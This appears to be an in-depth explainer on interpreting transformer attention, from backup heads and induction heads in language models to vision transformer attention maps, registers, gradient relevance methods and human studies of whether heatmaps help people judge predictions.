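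The researchers had tried replacing outputs with zero, but the results were noisy, so they used averages instead. The averages came from sentences with the same template but three random names, which keeps the grammar and removes the information about who is mentioned twice. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated, because all of them repeat a name. The choice of replacement for a head's output therefore determines which of the head's contributions the test can detect.

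Then they removed all three Name Movers at once, the heads with the largest positive direct effects. The score difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They used path patching on the damaged model to identify the eight strongest, which they named Backup Name Movers. In the undamaged model, four of these resembled Name Movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured or tracked "John". Their heatmaps in the undamaged model gave little sign that all eight would help to produce "Mary" once the Name Movers were removed.

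Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the cause may be dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so favors models that still work without any one part.

An invented example shows how compensation makes ablation hard to interpret. Each number is the amount that one part adds to the lead of "Mary" over "John".

| Run | Name Mover | Backup head | Everything else | Lead |
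|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Name Mover removed | 0 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Name Mover removed, backup kept at its normal output | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The Name Mover is responsible for 9% of the lead according to the second row and 86% according to the third. Both figures are correct. The 9% measures how much the model depends on the head, and the 86% measures how much the head contributed in the run that produced the answer. Explaining a particular prediction usually calls for the head's contribution in that run. A small effect from an ordinary ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head was irrelevant, just as leave-one-out undervalues "awful" when the review also contains "terrible".

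Keeping the backup at its normal output also has a drawback, since it puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

Compensation also makes it hard to know when a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the full model to within 0.1, compared with 0.46 for Wang and colleagues' own circuit. It looked worse only when they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, because the model had backups that the simpler circuit lacked. Their own circuit had a similar weakness. When they searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove, they found cases where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original score difference.

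### Induction heads

Reading attention patterns works best for induction heads. When a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the score for B as the next token. It depends on an earlier head that copies information about each token to the next position. Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in 2021.

The induction pattern is precise enough to measure automatically. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, grammar and meaning can't guide attention, so a head that consistently attends to the token after the current token's earlier copy is very probably matching sequences. Luger and colleagues use an induction score, a head's average weight on such pairs of tokens in ordinary text. This score misses looser versions of the behaviour. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "gleam" to the line break after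 "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. Its attention score depended on the shared "ee" sound, and it then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism that makes Haiku 3.5 continue "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They found that one set of heads marks the position of "Sally" as the name of an aunt, and a second set, at the final "Aunt", attends to positions with that mark. They then removed the mark only from the calculation of the second set's attention scores, without changing what those heads would copy. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Since the intervention changed only where the heads attended, it is unusually direct evidence that an attention pattern produced an answer.

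Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. They attribute the difference to later heads that compensate for the intervention, as in GPT-2.

A confirmed induction pattern doesn't establish what the head does in a given prompt. In the Mary and John circuit, two induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Induction heads usually make the word they attend to more likely to come next, but here later heads use their output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing the output of these two heads, and of two others that detect repeated words, with output from sentences with a different position signal. This lowered the score difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition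 Heads did. Output from sentences with a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect.

### Learning how far to trust each head

If heads differ so much in what they do, averaging them is a poor way to find the words that influenced an answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, attributes a sentence that a language model has written to its sources, such as the words or sentences of a document in the prompt. The score for source $s$ is

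$$\tau_s=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ pays to the source, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a coefficient for that head.

Suppose a model answers a question about a 21-yard field goal. One attention head gives "21" a weight of 0.6 and "stadium" 0.1, while a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the two heads puts "stadium" ahead, 0.45 to 0.35. Multiplying the first head's weights by 2 and the second's by 0.1, then adding them, puts "21" ahead, 1.21 to 0.28.

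AT2 learns the coefficients from erasure. For each of 2,000 training examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times, each time hiding a random set of about half the source tokens from every head and measuring the probability of the model's original answer. They chose the coefficients for which the summed scores of the remaining tokens best predicted that probability. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model but happens only once, and attributing a new answer then requires no erasure.

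They compared AT2 with three alternatives: averaging all heads, using gradients, and fitting a separate model of erasure effects for every answer, which takes 32 to 256 runs each time. In one test, they removed the five highest-ranked sources and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. (If the probability drops from 0.50 to 0.05, the fall is 2.3.) In the other, they removed random sets of sources and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities.

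On summarising articles and answering questions, AT2 consistently did better than gradients and averaged attention, and about as well as the separate models did with a substantial number of runs. It still did well on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones learned for the specific task. Attributing an answer took less than half the time of one ordinary run of the model, even when AT2 had to recompute attention weights that a fast kernel had discarded.

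These results are good evidence that attention weights contain much of the information needed to predict what erasure would do. They also partly avoid the problem of backup heads, which can't copy from a source that is hidden from every head. But AT2 was trained and evaluated with the same kind of test. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) warns that such measures favour methods built on similar removals. Measuring the drop after removing one source suits methods that delete sources one at a time, and the correlation test suits methods fitted to random removals.

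The 2026 paper also found that rankings depend on what the model learned in training as well as on the text in the prompt. Attribution methods that the paper adapted to determine whether an answer came from the prompt or from training scored about 0.5, close to chance. A high score for a sentence therefore doesn't prove that the answer came from it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues list two limits of their method, AT2. It adds up the separate effects of the sources, so it misses cases where two sources matter only in combination. The model's attention also depends on all the words it is considering writing next. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it will probably attend to words relevant to both, and one can't tell from the weights which of those words supported the one it wrote.

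Using a single coefficient per head is a further simplification, because it can correct for a head whose vectors are generally short but not for an individual token whose vector is short. It also cannot distinguish between a head's different functions, such as the three that Luger and colleagues found in the line-length head of Haiku 3.5.

### Why a head attended where it did

AT2 predicts which words mattered without explaining why the model attended to them. To explain this for a single pair of positions, Kamath and colleagues break each position's vector into features. Before softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the two vectors, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

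$$s=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j\big)+\text{remainder}$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the query position, $b_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the key position, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' vectors, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The remainder contains constants and anything the features don't capture. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features contribute most to the score, such as a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" at both positions.

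To measure what the attention then does, they calculate how much each head contributes to the link between a source feature $s$ in one layer and a target feature $t$ in the next:

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}O_hV_h\,v_s\big)\,\alpha_h$$

A heatmap shows only one factor, the attention weight $\alpha_h$. The factor in brackets measures how strongly the head's value and output matrices, $V_h$ and $O_h$, turn the source feature into the target feature, and it can be negative.

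In one example, Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku 3.5 whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. One group of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they don't. The groups write opposite signals, roughly "plausible" and "discordant". The attention shown by a dark cell linking the colour to "banana" can therefore lead to either answer, depending on which group the head belongs to.

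They tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in both groups' query calculations, while leaving the word "yellow" in the text. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

Other researchers look for why a head attends to particular tokens without starting from a large dictionary of features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the few directions in a vector through which information written at one token causes a head to attend to that token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few readable components, such as categories of meaning. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), by contrast, uses features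 and turns a head's calculation into rules about which pairs of them make an output feature more or less likely.

Explanations based on one kind of prompt may be too narrow. Kamath and colleagues studied a head that helps Haiku 3.5 pick the right option in multiple-choice questions by attending to options that the model has marked as correct. When Luger and colleagues examined the same head on general text, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to attend to whatever content the model has marked as relevant and about to be repeated. The labels in the Mary and John circuit come from 15 sentence templates, so they may also be too narrow.

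A list of feature pairs explains an attention score but not the final weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Luger and colleagues studied single pairs of positions and leave open how often heads rely on competition between positions. To test the head that linked "Ivory" to an unrelated "a", they wrote 185 sentences that each named five cities and claimed they were all in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. After the researchers subtracted the averages over countries and over cities, a country's query had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. The head therefore appears to lower the scores of a country's own cities, which would leave more attention for the foreign one, though the researchers didn't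 test the competition itself. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, and they think they have isolated only part of what this head does with places.

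## Reading attention maps in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them as a sequence of tokens, so it computes the same kind of attention weights as BERT. Turning those weights into a heatmap takes several steps, and each one affects what the viewer sees.

### From 197 weights to a picture

A vision transformer splits the standard 224 by 224 pixel input into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. The model multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector, adds position information, and puts a CLS token in front, for a total of 197 tokens. A classifier usually makes its prediction from the final CLS vector, so most attention maps show the CLS row of the last layer.

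Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, describe how to turn such a row into a picture. They leave out the CLS token's own entry, arrange the other 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the values of the nearest patches.

Enlarging a patch-level attention map to the size of the image adds smooth detail that the model never computed, as in Xu and colleagues' captioning maps. If two neighbouring patches have weights of 0.08 and 0.02, the enlarged map passes through 0.05 halfway between them. A small nodule in a medical scan could fit entirely inside one patch, in which case the map could not show where in the patch it lies.

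Smaller patches and larger images give sharper maps. Some of the best-known maps in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) come from 480-pixel images with 8-pixel patches, which gives 3,600 patches, about 18 times as many as in the standard set-up. However, these maps describe how the model processed the larger image, not how it would process a 224-pixel version.

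Leaving out the CLS entry and stretching the brightness scale can make an idle head look active, as hiding a sink does in text. In later layers, the vector at each patch, like the vector at each word in a text model, mixes information from several positions.

Papers differ in how they display attention heads. Caron and colleagues gave each head its own colour and found that different heads picked out different objects or parts, such as a small flag, which averaging would blend together. The survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes the common practice of averaging the last layer's heads and applying a threshold to get a mask of the object. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) shows 6 of a model's 24 heads in the main text, chosen by how concentrated their attention is, and all 24 in the appendix.

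A common thresholding method keeps the smallest set of patches that accounts for 60% of the attention. With weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the mask contains the first two patches and shows them as equal. A head that spread its attention evenly over 196 patches would still produce a mask of about 118 arbitrary patches, so a mask alone doesn't show that the head attended to some patches more than others.

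### Maps that outline objects

Caron and colleagues trained their model, DINO, without labels. Two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of an image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's earlier ones. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to learn how a part of a scene relates to the whole.

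DINO's CLS maps often follow the outlines of objects, although nothing in its training marked where the objects were. Caron and colleagues measured this on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, in which people had outlined the objects. They compared each mask $M$ with the outlined area $G$ by Jaccard similarity, the area the two share divided by the area that either covers:

$$J=\frac{|M\cap G|}{|M\cup G|}$$

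The table gives the scores, in percent, for a small vision transformer with 16-pixel patches.

| Training | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 |
| Labels | 27.3 |
| DINO | 45.9 |
| MoCo-v2, no labels | 46.3 |
| SwAV, no labels | 46.8 |
| BYOL, no labels | 47.8 |

A random mask covering 60% of the picture would score about 21 on an object that fills a quarter of it, so the model trained with labels did little better than chance. A score of 45.9 is a large improvement, but a mask with that score is still far from a precise outline. If the mask and the object were the same size, each would cover about 63% of the other. The masks keep 60% of the attention according to the main text and 80% according to the appendix, yet both report the same three scores, which makes the exact figures hard to reproduce.

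The other methods without labels did as well as DINO, so the effect doesn't depend on the details of DINO's training. Caron and colleagues argue that image labels reduce a picture's rich content to one category out of a few thousand. A model that only has to output "dog" can use any cue associated with dogs, and doesn't need to separate the dog from the sofa. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

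*Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the comparison at every layer on a different set of outlined images. In the later layers, the CLS maps were much worse for a model trained with labels and for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, than for models trained on images alone. The gap was smaller in the early and middle layers. Averaging the patches' attention maps instead of using the CLS row greatly improved CLIP's score in the final layer. A poor CLS map in the last layer therefore doesn't show that the model never located the object.

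An unconvincing attention map doesn't show that the model classifies badly. The small transformer trained with labels had less convincing maps than DINO, but it reached 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compared with 77.0% for a classifier built on DINO.

DINO's maps also depend little on the query. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* reports that DINO's attention tends to focus on the foreground object even when the query patch is in the background. Someone who clicks on a patch of grass and sees the dog highlighted may conclude that the model relates this grass to the dog, when almost any other patch would have highlighted the dog too.

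### Bright patches in the background

DINOv2, DINO's successor, did better on many tasks but poorly with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects from a vision transformer's internal features. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* and found isolated bright patches in DINOv2's attention maps, often in plain background. Models trained with labels (DeiT-III) and with captions (OpenCLIP) had them too, but the original DINO, whose maps had made the method popular, did not.

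Some patches had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, most lengths were between 0 and 100, and Darcet and colleagues counted the 2.37% of patches above 150 as outliers. The long vectors emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They mostly occurred at patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, such as a piece of sky.

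Darcet and colleagues then trained simple linear models to find out what a single patch's final vector contains.

| Task | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the patch's position (accuracy, %) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Reconstruct its pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Classify the image, ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Identify the type of aircraft (accuracy, %) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
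| Identify the type of car (accuracy, %) | 10.8 | 85.2 |

The high-norm patches had lost much of the information about their own part of the image and gained information about the whole image. A classifier using the vector from a patch of sky could identify an aircraft elsewhere in the image almost as well as one using the CLS token, which reached 87.3% accuracy. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store and process global information.

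When an attention map highlights a patch of sky in a picture of an aircraft, the evidence suggests that the CLS token is collecting a summary of the whole image that the model happened to store at that position, not that the model classifies aircraft by their background. These patches differ from the attention sink at a language model's beginning-of-sequence token, which holds no information about the particular text. Ordinary patches also need careful interpretation, because a single one chosen at random was enough to classify 65.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

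Outliers can also ruin a thresholded mask. If four background patches hold 60% of the attention, the mask consists of those four and leaves out the object.

### Adding registers

Darcet and colleagues addressed this by training the models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which start from learned vectors and represent no part of the image. The model discards them at the end. Adding one register removed the visible artefacts from DINOv2. The researchers settled on four, which increased computation by less than 2%.

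In the table, object discovery is LOST's score on one collection of photographs, the percentage of images in which it correctly located an object.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy, without → with registers | Object discovery, without → with registers |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Adding registers made the attention maps much cleaner and hardly changed classification accuracy. In DINOv2, registers recovered most of the lost object discovery performance, though the original DINO still scored higher, at 61.9.

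OpenCLIP's result arose because LOST used the model's value vectors, and the background spots appeared in the maps made from keys and queries but not in the one made from values. Darcet and colleagues infer that the step that computes the values filters out the outliers. In such a model, a bright background patch can receive a large weight but contribute little, much like SEP in BERT.

The registers took over the outlier patches' role of gathering global information. On the aircraft task, a classifier that read a single register scored 71.1%, close to the 73.3% achieved with outlier patches in the same model without registers. The ordinary patches held about as much local information as before. The model therefore still gathers global information in a few tokens, but a map of the 196 patches no longer shows them.

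Retraining a large model just to clean up its attention maps takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead proposes finding the neurons in an existing model whose activations create the high-norm vectors, then editing those activations while the model runs to imitate registers. An earlier method altered only the last layer's attention, whereas this one also aims to remove the outliers' effect on later layers. The resulting map therefore describes a modified model, and anyone using it to explain the original model's prediction has to check that the edit left the prediction unchanged.

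*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reassessed the problem across several architectures. It treats the longest 2% of each model's output vectors as outliers, so that models whose vectors have different typical lengths can be compared. But under this definition every model has outliers, even one with smooth maps like the original DINO. Darcet and colleagues based their cutoff on a visible gap between two groups of patches in one model, so a model could have no outliers. The percentile rule needs a second measurement, so the 2026 paper also compares how similar the tokens are within each group.

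### Sinks in vision-language models

A vision-language model passes vectors for the image patches and the text of the prompt to a language model. Each word the model writes has a row of attention weights covering the beginning-of-sequence token, the image patches, the prompt and the answer so far. Su and colleagues report two kinds of sink in these models, the first token, as in language models, and image patches with little content. An overlay on the photograph shows only the patches' weights, so it omits the first-token sink and the weights on the prompt and answer.

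Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, describe how attention can drift from the image to the words already written as an answer grows longer. Rescaling the overlay to full brightness for each word hides this drift.

Zhu and colleagues tried to make use of the first token, which the causal mask normally allows to attend only to itself. They lifted the mask for that token's row at one layer while the model processed the prompt, so the token could collect information from the image and the question. In four models, average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points compared with step-by-step prompting alone, which is about the size of the standard deviations they report. Some attention also shifted from the first token to tokens with content.

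After the intervention, the first token contains a summary of the image. Unlike in an ordinary model, a dark cell at that token may therefore mean that the model is using the image even though no patch is highlighted.

### One map for every class

Suppose a photograph contains a cat and a dog, and the CLS token gives the cat patch a weight of 0.5 and the dog patch 0.4. The model uses the same weights for every class. The scores for "cat" and "dog" differ only because the copied vectors affect them differently. A raw attention map doesn't show those effects, so it can't explain why the model answered "cat" and not "dog". Rollout has the same limitation, as it did with positive and negative reviews.

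The map can still support a weaker conclusion about where the CLS token drew its information. For a photograph with one object and a plain background, that may be all the viewer needs. But the map doesn't change with the class being predicted, which is especially clear in DINO because its CLS token is trained without labels. If two people build classifiers on the same DINO features, one for a dog's breed and one for the season, both get the same attention map for a given photograph. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* that clinicians typically need explanations of individual diagnoses. A chest X-ray may show both an enlarged heart and fluid around a lung, and a map that is the same for both findings doesn't show which area supported which finding.

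Gradients can supply the missing information. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, start with the score $y_c$ of the chosen class and calculate its gradient with respect to every attention weight. For each layer, they multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

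$$\bar{A}=\text{mean over heads of}\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A}\odot A\right)$$

They then carry a relevance matrix $R$ through the layers from first to last, beginning with the identity matrix:

$$R \leftarrow R+\bar{A}R$$

The map is the CLS row of the final $R$, without its CLS entry. The update is the same as multiplying $R$ by $I+\bar{A}$, so the method has the same structure as rollout but uses weighted gradients in place of plain attention.

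In the cat and dog example, suppose the gradients of the "cat" score are 3 for the cat patch and −2 for the dog patch. Multiplying them by the attention weights gives 1.5 and −0.8. Negative products are set to zero, so the map for "cat" keeps only the cat patch and doesn't show that the dog patch counted against "cat". If the gradients of the "dog" score are −1 and 4, the products are −0.5 and 1.6, and the map for "dog" keeps only the dog patch.

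The 2020 version of the method uses a relevance score in place of the attention weight $A$. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes this score by starting at the chosen class and working backwards through every layer, dividing the score among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. LRP requires special code for every type of layer. The 2021 version gives similar results without LRP.

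### Masking tests and outlines

Chefer and colleagues tested the 2020 version on a standard vision transformer, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also measured the average Jaccard similarity between the maps and outlines of the objects in 4,276 images. Grad-CAM, a baseline from convolutional networks, weights a layer's maps by their gradients. Partial LRP weights the last layer's heads by relevance.

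| Method | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

The 2021 version scored 17.32 and 54.61 on the two masking tests. Raw attention beat Grad-CAM in every column, and rollout clearly beat raw attention, unlike in most of the text classification tasks. Rollout was about one point behind the best method when the test masked the least relevant pixels first, so a map that ignores the class can still be good for finding pixels the prediction doesn't depend on.

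Most of the gain over raw attention came from gradients and relevance. Chefer and colleagues' method scored 18.01 on the first test when applied to the last layer alone, much closer to the full method's 17.03 than to raw attention's 23.99. The masking tests have the same weakness as other erasure tests, because an image with half its pixels missing is unlike anything in training.

Unlike the other columns, the last one scores a map by how well it covers the area that a person outlined, whether or not the model used that area. If a model recognises trains by the rails, a faithful map would highlight the rails and score close to zero, while a map that marked the centre of every photograph could score well. Chefer and colleagues themselves note that it isn't clear whether an explanation should contain the whole object or only the places that caused the model to choose the label.

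In this experiment, the five methods ranked in the same order whether they were scored by masking the most relevant pixels first or by overlap with the outlines. That suggests the classifier mostly relied on the objects themselves, so a map that followed the outlines was also likely to find the pixels that mattered. The two tests may disagree for a model that has learned a shortcut, and finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to look at such maps. DINO's Jaccard scores show that its maps match human outlines, but without a masking test they don't show whether a classifier built on DINO relies on the highlighted area.

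Results can also change with the architecture. Chefer and colleagues turned maps from DETR, an object detector with an encoder and a decoder, into masks of the objects it had found. Their 2021 method reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout, although rollout had done well on the image classifier. They lowered the overlap required for a match from 0.5 to 0.2 because the other methods were barely better than chance at a stricter setting.

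Even a map that passes both tests shows only a location, and the viewer has to infer what the model detected there. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, changed the class a vision transformer assigned to an image by making barely noticeable changes to the image. If a map highlighted the same dog in both versions, the viewer would see the same evidence for two different classes.

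## Whether heatmaps help people understand predictions

Most tests of heatmaps examine the model, by masking inputs or comparing maps with outlines, but some examine the people who look at the maps. In these studies of people, researchers measure different things and call them all usefulness, and a heatmap can do well on one measure for reasons unrelated to the others.

| What researchers measure | What participants do | What can raise the score without a faithful heatmap |
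|---|---|---|
| Liking | Rate how helpful or sensible the heatmap is | It marks the words the reader would have picked |
| Agreement with people | Mark important words or regions, or read while a camera tracks their eyes | Model and reader both favour eye-catching words |
| Trust | Decide whether to follow the model's prediction | Any extra detail, even a random one |
| Predicting the output | Guess how the model will respond to an input | The response is easy to guess anyway |
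| Detecting errors | Judge whether the model's answer is right | Participants know the answer themselves |
| Joint decisions | Solve the task with the model's help | The model is usually right and people follow it more |

The annotators who preferred Mohankumar and colleagues' heatmaps for Yelp reviews, for example, gave evidence of liking only.

Whether more trust leads to better decisions depends on how good the model is. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task the model is right with probability $p$, and that people follow it with probability $t$ whether or not it is right. They then answer correctly with probability

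$$p\,t+(1-p)(1-t)$$

If a heatmap raises $t$, the share of the model's predictions that people accept, from 0.7 to 0.8, their accuracy rises from 65% to 72% when the model is right 87% of the time. Their accuracy stays at 50% when the model is right half the time, and falls from 46% to 44% when the model is right 40% of the time. In all three cases, people are no better at telling a good prediction from a bad one.

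### Medical experts and highlighted abstracts

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, measured how much specialists liked attention heatmaps. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. A browser extension showed them the category predicted by XLNet, a transformer that reads whole texts much as BERT does, and the predicted probability. It also marked words in the abstract according to XLNet's attention weights, averaged over the heads of its last layer.

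After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlights and the probability were on a scale from 1 to 5. The probability averaged above 4 for every type of article. The highlights averaged between about 1.6 and 2.6, depending on the type of article and the style of highlighting.

XLNet had an average F1 score of 0.97 on this task, so the highlights could add little for an expert who saw the predicted category and a high probability. Experts might have rated the highlights higher if the model had made more mistakes. Averaging the attention heads could also have lowered the ratings.

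The style of highlighting mattered. On systematic reviews, darker background colours averaged 2.58, while bars of different lengths under the words averaged 1.75. Guidelines for charts usually favour length because people compare two lengths more accurately than two shades. The experts may not have needed that accuracy, since someone skimming an abstract wants to know where to look.

Carvallo and colleagues also asked the experts about their workload. The scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

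| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Brightness of the text | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars under the words | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Highlighting with background colour seemed to make the work a little easier, which is the best result for attention highlights in this study. But with five experts and standard deviations of 16 to 31 points, the differences could easily be due to chance. Carvallo and colleagues report the experts' impressions, but not whether the highlights made their sorting faster or more accurate.

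### Whether models attend where people look

Researchers can also compare attention weights with records of where people look. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) used eye-tracking data from people reading sentences in two sentiment datasets. When it compared four words per sentence from the model with four from the readers, about 50% matched on one dataset and about 40% on the other, more than with random weights.

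Such overlap percentages need a chance baseline. Two random choices of four words from an eight-word sentence share half their words on average, while two from a twenty-word sentence share a fifth. An overlap of 50% could therefore be no better than chance or well above it, depending on sentence length.

Models whose attention is more like people's don't reliably perform better either. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) recorded the eye movements of 23 people for *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, a study of models that answer questions about a text. They report that among LSTMs and convolutional networks, models with more human-like attention gave better answers. This was not true among XLNet models, although XLNet did best on the task.

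*Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that image models that distinguish closely related categories performed better when their attention was closer to people's. But training only reduces the error rate, regardless of where the model attends, so a model's attention won't necessarily match people's.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a heatmap is faithful, for the same reason that overlap with outlined objects doesn't.

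### Judging whether an answer is right

An explanation ought to help people notice when a model is wrong. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* using visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a photograph. Their model was a small transformer with 4 layers of 12 heads that chose among 3,129 possible answers. Participants saw the photograph and the question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with a bonus for accuracy. Some also saw a map of the last layer's attention, averaged over all heads and all attending tokens.

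Participants were right 57.18% of the time without a map and 56.87% of the time with the attention map. With 3,300 judgements in the first group and 3,000 in the second, chance alone could produce a gap several times as large. The map made no detectable difference, and both groups did only slightly better than guessing.

To find the reason, Ray and colleagues examined how people read the maps. For each photograph and question, they had a record of where people looked to find the answer. They measured a map's relevance by its rank correlation with that record. Participants expected the model to answer correctly more often when the map was more relevant.

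That rule doesn't work well because the model looked at the relevant parts of the image almost as much when it was wrong (average relevance 0.31) as when it was right (0.32). In one example, the model was asked "What kind of truck is this?" and answered "pickup" for a dump truck, even though the map covered the truck. The map showed where the model had attended, but not that it had misidentified the truck.

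Participants treated a heatmap of where the model collected information as evidence of what it concluded. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the photograph of the cat and the dog.

#### Maps of likely errors

Ray and colleagues then trained a second network to predict whether the model would fail on a given question. They used Grad-CAM to mark the parts of the photograph that led this second network to predict failure, and showed the resulting error map beside an attention map. If both maps highlighted the truck, the viewer could infer that the model was looking at the truck but might misread it.

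They also tried two new attention maps. One came from a single head in a single layer, chosen because its relevance differed most between right and wrong answers. The other came from the second network, which they trained to imitate where people look. The table gives participants' accuracy in percent.

| What participants saw | All questions | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
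| Photograph and question only | 57.18 | 64.02 | 49.31 |
| Averaged attention map | 56.87 | 63.16 | 49.56 |
| Single-head map and error map | 60.00 | 59.53 | 60.42 |
| Human-like map and error map | 60.13 | 65.21 | 55.06 |

The gain was about three percentage points, although Ray and colleagues describe it as a 30% improvement. With the single-head map and the error map, the share of the model's mistakes that participants caught rose by 11 percentage points, but they also doubted more of its correct answers. Part of the change therefore came from participants becoming more suspicious of the model's answers in general.

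The rest of the difference could have several causes. No group saw a new attention map without the error map, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The groups also can't all have seen the same questions, and some sets may have been easier. Each question went to five participants, so the first group's 3,300 judgements cover 660 questions and the second group's 3,000 cover 600.

The second network predicted the model's failures with about 70% accuracy, compared with 60% for the participants, so people would have done better by following its predictions than by studying the two maps. The experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study also found a number more helpful than highlights.

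The map trained to look human was not the most informative. Its relevance was much higher than that of the other maps, at 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, so it looked convincing in both cases. Ray and colleagues scored maps by how clearly their relevance separated right answers from wrong ones. The single-head map scored 3.87, the human-like map 2.56, and the original attention map 0.4.

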